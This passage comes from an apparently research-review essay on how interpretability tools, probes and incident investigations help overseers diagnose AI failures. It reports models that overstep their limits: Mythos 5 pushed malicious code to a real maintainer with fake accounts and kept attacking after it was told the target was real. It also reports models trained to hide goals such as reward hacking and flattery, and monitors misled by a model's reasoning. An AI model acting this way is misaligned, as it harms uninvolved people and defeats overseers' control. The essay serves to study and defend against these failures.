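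Participants justified their conclusions differently once they had sliders. Before that, the two who strongly trusted the attributions did so because the attributions seemed plausible. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. But only one person understood what a slider did. Five of the others thought it adjusted the model's weights or retrained it. That mistake is harmless when fixing one image, but a developer who made it might expect the fix to last.

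A method called SHIFT does make such a fix last. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, a person inspects a graph of the features behind a model's decisions and removes the irrelevant ones. For example, if a model that predicts people's professions relies on their gender, the person can remove the features that respond to feminine pronouns. The descriptions matter more here than with the sliders, because the person must decide which features are irrelevant to every case, not just watch one prediction. The descriptions may also depend on the autoencoder's training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) considers an autoencoder trained on data in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. A feature learned from such data might mix the two, and removing it could damage the model's ability to recognize a profession.

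### Naming the cause of an agent's failure

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which 70 people had to work out why a virtual robot failed to make coffee. The robot had learned by trial and error to maximize a reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The room never changed during training, so moving or removing an object afterwards could make the robot fail.

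All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the right action. A network trained alongside the agent produced these pictures by predicting earlier states from later ones. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

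| Change to the room | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The pictures more than doubled the success rate without taking participants any extra time. Because the researchers assigned the pictures at random and knew the right answers, this is good evidence that counterfactual information can help people without technical training identify a cause, but weaker evidence about accounts of a model's internal steps. The agent had learned only about the original room, so the generated pictures probably resembled it, and participants could look for the difference between two images. An ordinary picture of the original room might have helped as much.

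Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures to control the agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they didn't test this. In these scenarios, knowing the cause is almost enough to correct the failure, since someone who knows that the stove has moved can move it back. People who saw the pictures also trusted the agent more, though it had failed in every video.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) gave 18 computer science undergraduates something closer to a mechanistic account. Their system, ELIA, shows heatmaps, a map of the kinds of task a model recognizes, and a graph of the features that lead from a prompt to the next word. A second AI model explains each display in prose. On multiple-choice questions about the displays, students new to language models scored 95 percent and the most experienced students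 scored 100 percent.

Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system lowered the barrier for beginners. However, no group answered the questions without it, and the scores were too high for experience to make much difference. The students preferred interactive displays, found the heatmap the hardest to use, and often felt overwhelmed by the full feature graph. The study shows that students can answer questions about an account of a model's computation when prose accompanies it. Because the students had no failure to correct, the study doesn't show whether they could have used the account for anything.

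### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. This turns Woodward's requirement for explanations into an experiment. Their system, CHIVE, produces explanations and tests them in four steps:

1. A target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
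2. A stronger model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 percent of the time.
3. An agent forms hypotheses about the cause. For each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

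In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave 9 as the highest. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, and neutral names suppressed it.

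This meets the definition of a cause, and it gives users a correction they could apply straight away, which is to change the names. A probe that flagged the answer as wrong would not have given anyone a reason to do that. The investigation needed no access to Gemma's activations, and the investigating model's computing cost about two dollars. The investigation doesn't explain why the names mislead Gemma, and a developer who wanted to remove the tendency would still have to find training data that removes it.

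### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test whether interpretability tools help an AI auditor understand behaviour. The auditor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had moved the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. They also dropped behaviours without a concrete cause and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

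Some auditors could also call one of three tools up to five times per question. The first tool lists active sparse autoencoder features with their descriptions. The second is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The third is a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. The table gives the AUROC for three auditors.

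| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any auditor, and two tools clearly worsened Gemini's performance. The result was the same with a second target model, with different numbers of tool calls, and after another AI model tried overnight to find better prompts for using the tools.

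The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 questions where the edit did change the behaviour, and found that they explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 questions (0.6 percent). Vaguer hints of a link appeared for 47 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30 percent of those that didn't, but these hints added almost nothing to what the auditor could infer from the conversation.

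The descriptions did sometimes help. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained an odd expression in some machine-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that trick but never the code's origin, so the auditor correctly inferred that Gemma would give the same explanation for the expression on its own.

In another case, plausible descriptions misled the auditor. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the auditor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the descriptions, the auditor had noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

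### Searching for a hidden behaviour

The CHIVE auditors knew which behaviour they had to explain, but an auditor may also have to discover that a model has a problem at all. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which four teams of people investigated a model without knowing what its developers had trained it to do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four discovered its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it. The game shows that people can succeed at this, but four teams are too few to establish which tools helped them succeed, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

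Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models by training Llama 3.3 70B in four ways to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalized confessions. The agent could chat with the model, use one additional tool, and make ten guesses. It repeated each investigation 16 times.

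With chat alone, the agent identified 35.5 percent of the behaviours. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Like the other most successful tools, it didn't examine the model's internals.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The plain-text method reached 86.6 percent on the same models. The activation tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 points for one kind of model and 3.8 for the other.

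An internal tool was very useful in some cases that the averages obscure. One model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoder features, it succeeded in 8 of 16, after features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With two methods that only varied the prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

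At other times the agent had the evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder's features for the format of competitive programming problems were a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce accurate evidence without improving the agent's conclusions.

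They attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of coming up with the right hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues are more optimistic about this step and argue that it is harder to tell which hypothesis is right. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. For every case, the Claude models named the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

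These positions are compatible because the two tasks start from different information. Guessing why a model answered in Russian is easier than guessing, from ordinary conversations, that it opposes certain laws. An overseer who receives a probe's flag is closer to the first situation, because they already have a particular output to explain. A tool that suggests causes may help that overseer less than a test that rules out the wrong ones.

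### When the model's own explanation is available

An auditor can also ask the model why it did something. A study that ignores this may credit an interpretability tool with information the auditor would have obtained by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder, and built 720 small models to control for it.

Each model learned a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions from ten named facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether logging is off and how closely people are watching. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on facts that didn't affect their decisions, and the rest learned no explanations. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and one other source of information,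 then had to predict the model's decisions on new cases. The table gives the auditor's accuracy.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
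| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for explanations worked best when they were truthful, but was slightly worse than having no help when they were misleading. The auditor can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is truthful, so a tool that helps in both cases has an advantage.

Only two internal tools, gradient attribution and relevance patching, helped reliably, and both produce attributions. Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the decision is to small changes in each part of the input, and relevance patching is a related but more elaborate method. Circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another and comes closest to a mechanistic account, was no better than having no tool. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason when they analysed the scores that several tools gave each fact.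 Attribution scores depended mainly on whether the fact mattered to the decision, while scores from most other tools depended more on which fact it was, so "logging" might score highly whether or not the rule used it.

This is the clearest comparison between attributions and more detailed internal accounts, and the attributions helped more. But the task suited them, because every possible cause was a named fact in the prompt, so a score for each fact was almost the ideal form for the answer. Relevance patching raised the auditor's score for identifying the relevant facts from 62 to 78, on a measure that counts both missed facts and false ones. Its predictions improved by less than 5 points because it still had to work out the exact thresholds. On the most complicated rules, accuracy was between 57 and 61 percent with every tool.

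Zhong and colleagues used a model with only 2 billion parameters and did not let the auditor choose which cases to examine. They still consider the weak results worrying, because a real audit would be harder.

### From AI auditors to people

Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as an explicit substitute for human readers. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. They then gave Qwen a prompt, the text one of these models had generated, and descriptions of one to five sparse autoencoder features, and asked it whether that model had been trained on toxic or harmless comments. Three features contained almost all the information an ideal reasoner could have used, but Qwen's accuracy rose by only 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five.

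The gap suggests that the difficulty was in using the information. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which told Qwen to base its judgement first on the generated text. A person with different instructions, or with practice using the features, might have done better or worse. The experiment shows how to measure unused information, but it provides no evidence about people's behaviour.

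People may gain less than AI auditors from the same tools because raw internal data is long and full of irrelevant detail. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their tools' output several times before even an agent could use it. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, an auditor could request descriptions of up to 160 positions in a conversation for each question, and few people would read them all carefully.

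People might also gain more than Opus 4.8 did, because they have more room to improve. Opus was already good at predicting the effect of an edit from the conversation alone. In the hotel review and sentiment experiments, explanations likewise helped most with the task that people did badly unaided. Karvonen and colleagues found some direct evidence that the reader's ability matters. They trained models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations helped weaker AI readers predict what the model would do but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong. A person who is worse than Opus at predicting a model's behaviour might similarly benefit from a tool that did not help Opus.

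The large drop in Gemini's score is another reason for caution, since GPT-5.5 and Opus used the same tool with hardly any loss. If one AI auditor's result doesn't predict another's, it is unlikely to predict a person's precisely. The results do apply directly to an overseer who delegates the investigation to an AI auditor and acts on its report.

### What read-only tests leave out

A defender of mechanistic research could object that most of these tests left out interventions, its most important part. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, researchers regard an interpretation as faithful only when interventions confirm that the features it highlights cause the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' tools could only read activations, so their results count against using descriptions of activations to identify causes, not against a complete mechanistic account.

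Karvonen and colleagues deliberately made the auditor read-only. An auditor who could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and one who could steer the model would come close to doing so. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best a read-only auditor could do. They also suggest that the missing causal links may be in the model's weights or circuits, in which case better descriptions of activations would not supply them.

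Letting an auditor intervene on a model can help or hurt. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could steer the target model towards confession or towards honesty. Steering towards confession was one of the two best internal tools and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool in the study and reduced success from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

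Changing the prompt is also an intervention, and for the randomNum error it was enough to find both a cause and a correction. Interventions inside the model would be most valuable where no prompt edit isolates the suspected cause. For example, a model might behave well because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt could also change the task. Steering against the suspicion might leave the task unchanged, but only if the steering direction affects nothing else. Researchers would have to check this with controls, such as the random directions in Basu and colleagues' repairs.

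Developers already rely on readings of a model's internal states in cases like this. In a summary of the CHIVE work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss published safety assessments that report what a model believed, for instance that it thought bypassing its permissions was legitimate. Such a finding is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues consider these readings valuable evidence about internal states, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as suggestive until someone has tested them with an intervention.

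## Reports from deployed probes and incident investigations

Unlike researchers who plant a failure in a model, companies and government testers have to deal with failures whose cause they don't already know. Their reports are most useful when they include the diagnosis, who acted on it, what they changed, and whether anyone checked that the change worked. Investigators of a serious incident usually want to know its cause, but probes in production usually provide only a label.

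### Probes that filter requests

McKenzie and colleagues proposed their high-stakes probe as a first filter before a closer check, but they tested it on datasets, so no overseer acted on its flags. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. At Google DeepMind, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run on public versions of Gemini.

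The classification is a single label, and software acts on it. In the tested design, the probe has two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for classification. On test data, consulting the language model about 8 percent of the time produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. A version that cost roughly a fiftieth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better on the test data than Flash alone.

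A short calculation shows why a label can be enough here. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that passing a harmful request costs L, blocking a legitimate one costs B, and a closer check costs k and is always right. The expected costs are then

- pass: pL
- block: (1 − p)B
- check: k

The system should pass the request if p is below k/L, block it if p is above 1 − k/B, and otherwise check it. With invented values of L = 100, B = 10 and k = 1, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.90. The calculation doesn't include why the model might have complied, such as a jailbreak or a gap in its training. Attackers' requests closely resemble those of people defending their own networks, so knowing more about the user would help by changing p.

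When the probe itself failed, its developers needed to know why. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. One problem was that averaging over a long prompt can drown out a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, and it did better on long prompts. They found that the better design also needed varied training data.

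Kramár and colleagues call the deployment successful, but their error rates come from test sets, so they can't measure how many attacks the deployed probes stopped or how many legitimate users they obstructed. The new methods also did little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. When an attacker rewords a request until its score drops, the score no longer corresponds to p, and the thresholds are no longer optimal. Kramár and colleagues also cite two studies by Cunningham and colleagues (2025, 2026) that found probes to be a promising and inexpensive way to detect misuse and jailbreaks.

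### An attack during a security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs by its model Claude Mythos 5.

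In the most serious run, the model failed to solve its task by permitted means. It then tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI could correct the test environment without knowing why the model had targeted real developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI was adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and had searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI also stopped allowing internet access by default. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The search could reveal earlier incidents, but it doesn't test the new controls.

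AISI's full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), started from the obvious hypothesis that the model attacked people because it thought they were simulated, since it had called them "personas".

The researchers tested this by replaying the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and they took the summary from just before the model submitted its code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications that suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. The model then continued its task with simulated responses, so nothing it did reached the internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from zero to 16. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits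 of the task.

When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications.

This is strong evidence that missing information didn't cause the attack, at least from that point on. It is weaker evidence that a false belief didn't cause it, because the model sometimes still described the maintainer as simulated after reading the clarifications. Controlling what the summary said did not let the researchers control what the model concluded from it. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the model's reasoning may have caused its conduct or may only have justified a plan it was already following.

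A direct prohibition worked much better than facts about the maintainer. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. An overseer could use this result without knowing what the model believed, but would have to anticipate the attack to prohibit it, and the model sometimes disobeyed even then.

Anthropic ran its own replays and reached a similar result. Tech Times UK reports that the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack. In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5 percent.

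### From "motivated reasoning" to a cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended on what would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers use such files. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

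The label describes a pattern in the model's reasoning and rules out an unbiased mistake, but it doesn't identify the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that allows a task to continue, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

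To test whether other models would also behave this way, they built 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task. When a model stopped short of this, they read its reasoning to find the main cause.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
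| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same rate but may need different corrections. GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller, so its rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it might behave differently on a real network.

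Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much of the improvement would carry over to a real network.

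### A company revises its diagnosis

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. It described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis in September in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, which concludes that the models' reasoning was biased and their conduct reckless. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said.

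The incidents could share a label such as "attacked a real system", but the models responded to different corrections. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed the task allowed the attack. In replays with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 had published malicious software on a public repository. Evidence that the internet was real affected its statements more than its actions. At one point in the transcript, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, while the share in which it acted outside the test stayed near 45 percent.

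Stronger evidence changed the model's behavior. When a tool's output included an explicit statement that a server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The timing of a warning also mattered. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing in its context, in 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder.

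Timing may help explain why AISI's clarifications failed. They were part of a long summary, and the model had already begun acting against the maintainer. This also suggests that anyone running such an agent could correct the problem by repeating the limits immediately before risky actions. Anthropic found the effect of timing by editing transcripts, without having to read the model's activations.

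Anthropic also read Mythos 5's activations, using natural-language autoencoders and a tool that compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. The readings weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic warns that autoencoder descriptions can be made up. It places more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, mainly because researchers have more experience with them. Those sources also have problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when it was told they would stay private, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

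Anthropic then searched its training records and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training progressed, which suggests that the exercises weren't directly rewarding the bias. Although Anthropic hadn't found the original cause, adding more exercises designed to improve alignment reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept separate from training.

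The newer models' behavior depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. In AISI's runs, the two newer models reached the final stage of an attack 1 percent of the time or less. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither figure shows how the models behave in general.

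Anthropic also checked which monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. An overseer who only needed to stop the attack would have found a correct label more useful than the model's mistaken account of what it was doing.

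### Readings of internals in system cards

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes findings from the system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. While a version of that model worked on a task, a tool that puts activations into words described it as "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". Anthropic didn't observe the behaviour in the final version. On a test of destructive actions in production systems, the final model failed 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6.

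The reading may explain what the model was doing, but it doesn't explain what in its training led it to cheat. The later improvement doesn't show that the reading helped, since a developer can change many things between versions.

Karvonen and colleagues re-examined a case in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The diagnosis in this case comes closer to one a developer could act on, because the suspected cause was mismatched pairs in the training data. A developer could correct the pairs, retrain the model and count the replies in the wrong language. But older Claude models could usually guess this cause, so the developers might have found it without reading the activations.

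System cards can also miss a problem altogether. Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's challenges, Mythos 5 was more than seven times as likely as Opus 4.8 to try to deliver malicious code, although Opus 4.8's measured rate may be too low because it ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It has since added to its tests a security exercise that has no permitted solution.

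### Comparison, selection and self-reporting

The replays compare one version of a transcript with another, but the investigations have no comparison group. Anthropic's investigators used written reasoning, follow-up questions, edited transcripts and activation readings together. To find out what the readings contributed, a second team would have to investigate the same incidents without them, and both teams' corrections would have to be tested on new cases. Similarly, finding out what a probe contributes in production would require comparing traffic handled with the probe to similar traffic handled without it.

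Published cases are also unrepresentative, because a dramatic attack attracts an investigation, while harmful requests that a probe misses may go unnoticed. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The company found no further incidents of similar severity. However, its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents, and the larger search may have missed kinds of incidents that its designers did not anticipate.

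Google evaluated its own probes, Anthropic evaluated its own models, and AISI investigated an incident in its own test, so each had the best access to the evidence but also a reason to prefer some explanations over others. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and findings, so their agreement isn't fully independent, but each published its own analysis, which made their disagreement about the newer models public. Anthropic has released the transcript of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, and both AISI and Anthropic have given METR, an independent evaluator, material to review.

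## A study design that would show which kind of diagnosis helps

The investigations of Mythos 5 had no comparison group, and Joshi's participants saw a label, a cause and a recommended fix together. To learn which kind of diagnosis improves corrections, a team could randomly assign people to see different diagnoses of the same failures, ask each person to choose a correction, and test that correction on new cases.

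A customer-service agent like the one that sent the false refund message would be a good subject, because researchers can check its messages against company records. The cause shares, error rates and scores that illustrate the design are invented.

### Same labels, different causes

Suppose the agent fails in three ways. It reports an action that never happened (a false completion), acts on another customer's order (a wrong record) or states a company rule that doesn't exist (an invented policy). The team can plant the cause of each failure in the prompt, in a tool or in training:

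| Label | Cause in the prompt | Cause in a tool | Cause in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False completion | Instruction to close every ticket | Failed payment returns "request received" | Examples that claim success too early |
| Wrong record | Instruction to use the first match | Search lists orders without names | Examples that skip the name check |
| Invented policy | Instruction never to admit ignorance | Failed policy search returns an old page | Examples with confident guesses |

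The matching corrections are to rewrite the prompt, repair the tool or retrain the model.

The team builds two sets of failures from these nine combinations. In the one-cause set, every false completion comes from the prompt, every wrong record from a tool and every invented policy from training. In the mixed set, each label includes failures from all three causes. In both sets, the prompt causes 50 percent of the failures, tools cause 30 percent and training causes 20 percent. The team presents the sets to participants as two separate companies and provides an information sheet for each, listing the causes behind each label and how common they are.

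Labels and mechanistic accounts should lead to equally good corrections in the one-cause set, where anyone who knows the label can look up the cause. In the mixed set, the label leaves three possible causes, so an accurate account should lead to better choices. Ignoring anything a reader could learn from the transcript, the highest possible rates of correct choices are:

| Information | One-cause set | Mixed set |
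|---|---|---|
| Overall cause shares | 50% | 50% |
| Label | 100% | 50% |
| Label and an account that is right 80% of the time | 100% | 80% |

The last figure assumes that wrong accounts point equally often to each of the other two causes. Under that assumption, following the account is the best policy in the mixed set even when it points to training, the rarest cause. Correct accounts of training failures make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all cases, while prompt failures wrongly blamed on training make up 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

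The two sets differ only in how labels relate to causes. If mechanistic accounts helped only because the longer text made people more careful, they should help in both sets. An advantage found only in the mixed set is much easier to explain by what the account reveals about the cause. However, if nearly everyone chooses correctly in the one-cause set, extra care can't improve results there, which is one reason to include a placebo. A study of whatever failures were available couldn't make this comparison, because its result would depend on how many causes each label happened to have.

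Labels with several causes seem to be common. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared eight broad categories of AI agent failure with finer groups based on the agent's mistake in *ProbeAgent*. The category "incomplete" contained 264 failures from 163 of the finer groups. Some agents planned a necessary step but didn't take it, while others did the work but stopped before saving the file. The number of groups depends heavily on how finely the method divides failures. Removing one constraint reduced the total from 505 to 23.

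### Planting and checking the causes

The team can show that each planted cause produces the failure by removing one suspect at a time and rerunning the agent. For a cause in training, this means swapping in the model from before the extra training. The thresholds that Karvonen and colleagues used would make a good rule for including a case in the study. Removing the planted cause must lower the failure rate by at least 50 percentage points, and removing any other suspect must change it by no more than 15.

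Their 30 runs per condition would be too few for the 15-point limit. If the agent fails about half the time, a change with no effect will appear to move the failure rate by more than 15 points in about a quarter of tests. With 100 runs per condition, this happens in about 3 percent of tests.

Every transcript should also contain instructions and tool messages that look suspicious but have no effect. If a forceful instruction appeared only when the prompt was the cause, participants could spot the cause without a diagnosis. The team can find them by testing different wordings, then include them in the cases where something else is the cause.

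One cause can mask the effect of another. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, describes a model that was asked to improve a funding email and sometimes disclosed that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the disclosure rate only after the researchers had also removed several other motives. The team should therefore test suspected causes together as well as separately, and exclude failures with two interacting causes from the main comparison.

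Planted causes might also give mechanistic accounts an unfair advantage. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave concepts in a model's activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so a tool can find the planted behaviour by looking for anything unrelated to the prompt. In natural failures, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the value of internal tools depended on the method used to train the behaviour into the model, so the team should plant its training causes by at least two methods.

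The study should also include some natural failures. Hallucinations are a good source because they can share a label but have different causes. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) separates false answers a model gives because it lacks the knowledge from those it gives despite having it. Changing the prompt improved accuracy significantly more when the model had the knowledge, while a model without it needed an outside source. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) suggests testing for this knowledge by rewording the question without adding hints. If the model answers correctly, it had access to the knowledge. The overseer would then choose between changing the prompt and giving the model a reference source.

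### What each group sees

Everyone sees the transcript and knows that the agent failed. Most groups also see the label, because an overseer with a probe would normally have one already. The six groups see:

- **No diagnosis.** People may still work out the label from the transcript.
- **Label.** For example, "false completion".
- **Label and past success rates.** The display states how often each correction has worked on failures with this label.
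- **Label and attribution.** The attribution is a heatmap of the transcript.
- **Label and mechanistic account.** For example, a paragraph might explain that the words "request received" activate features associated with completed payments, and that switching these features off nearly eliminates the false claim.
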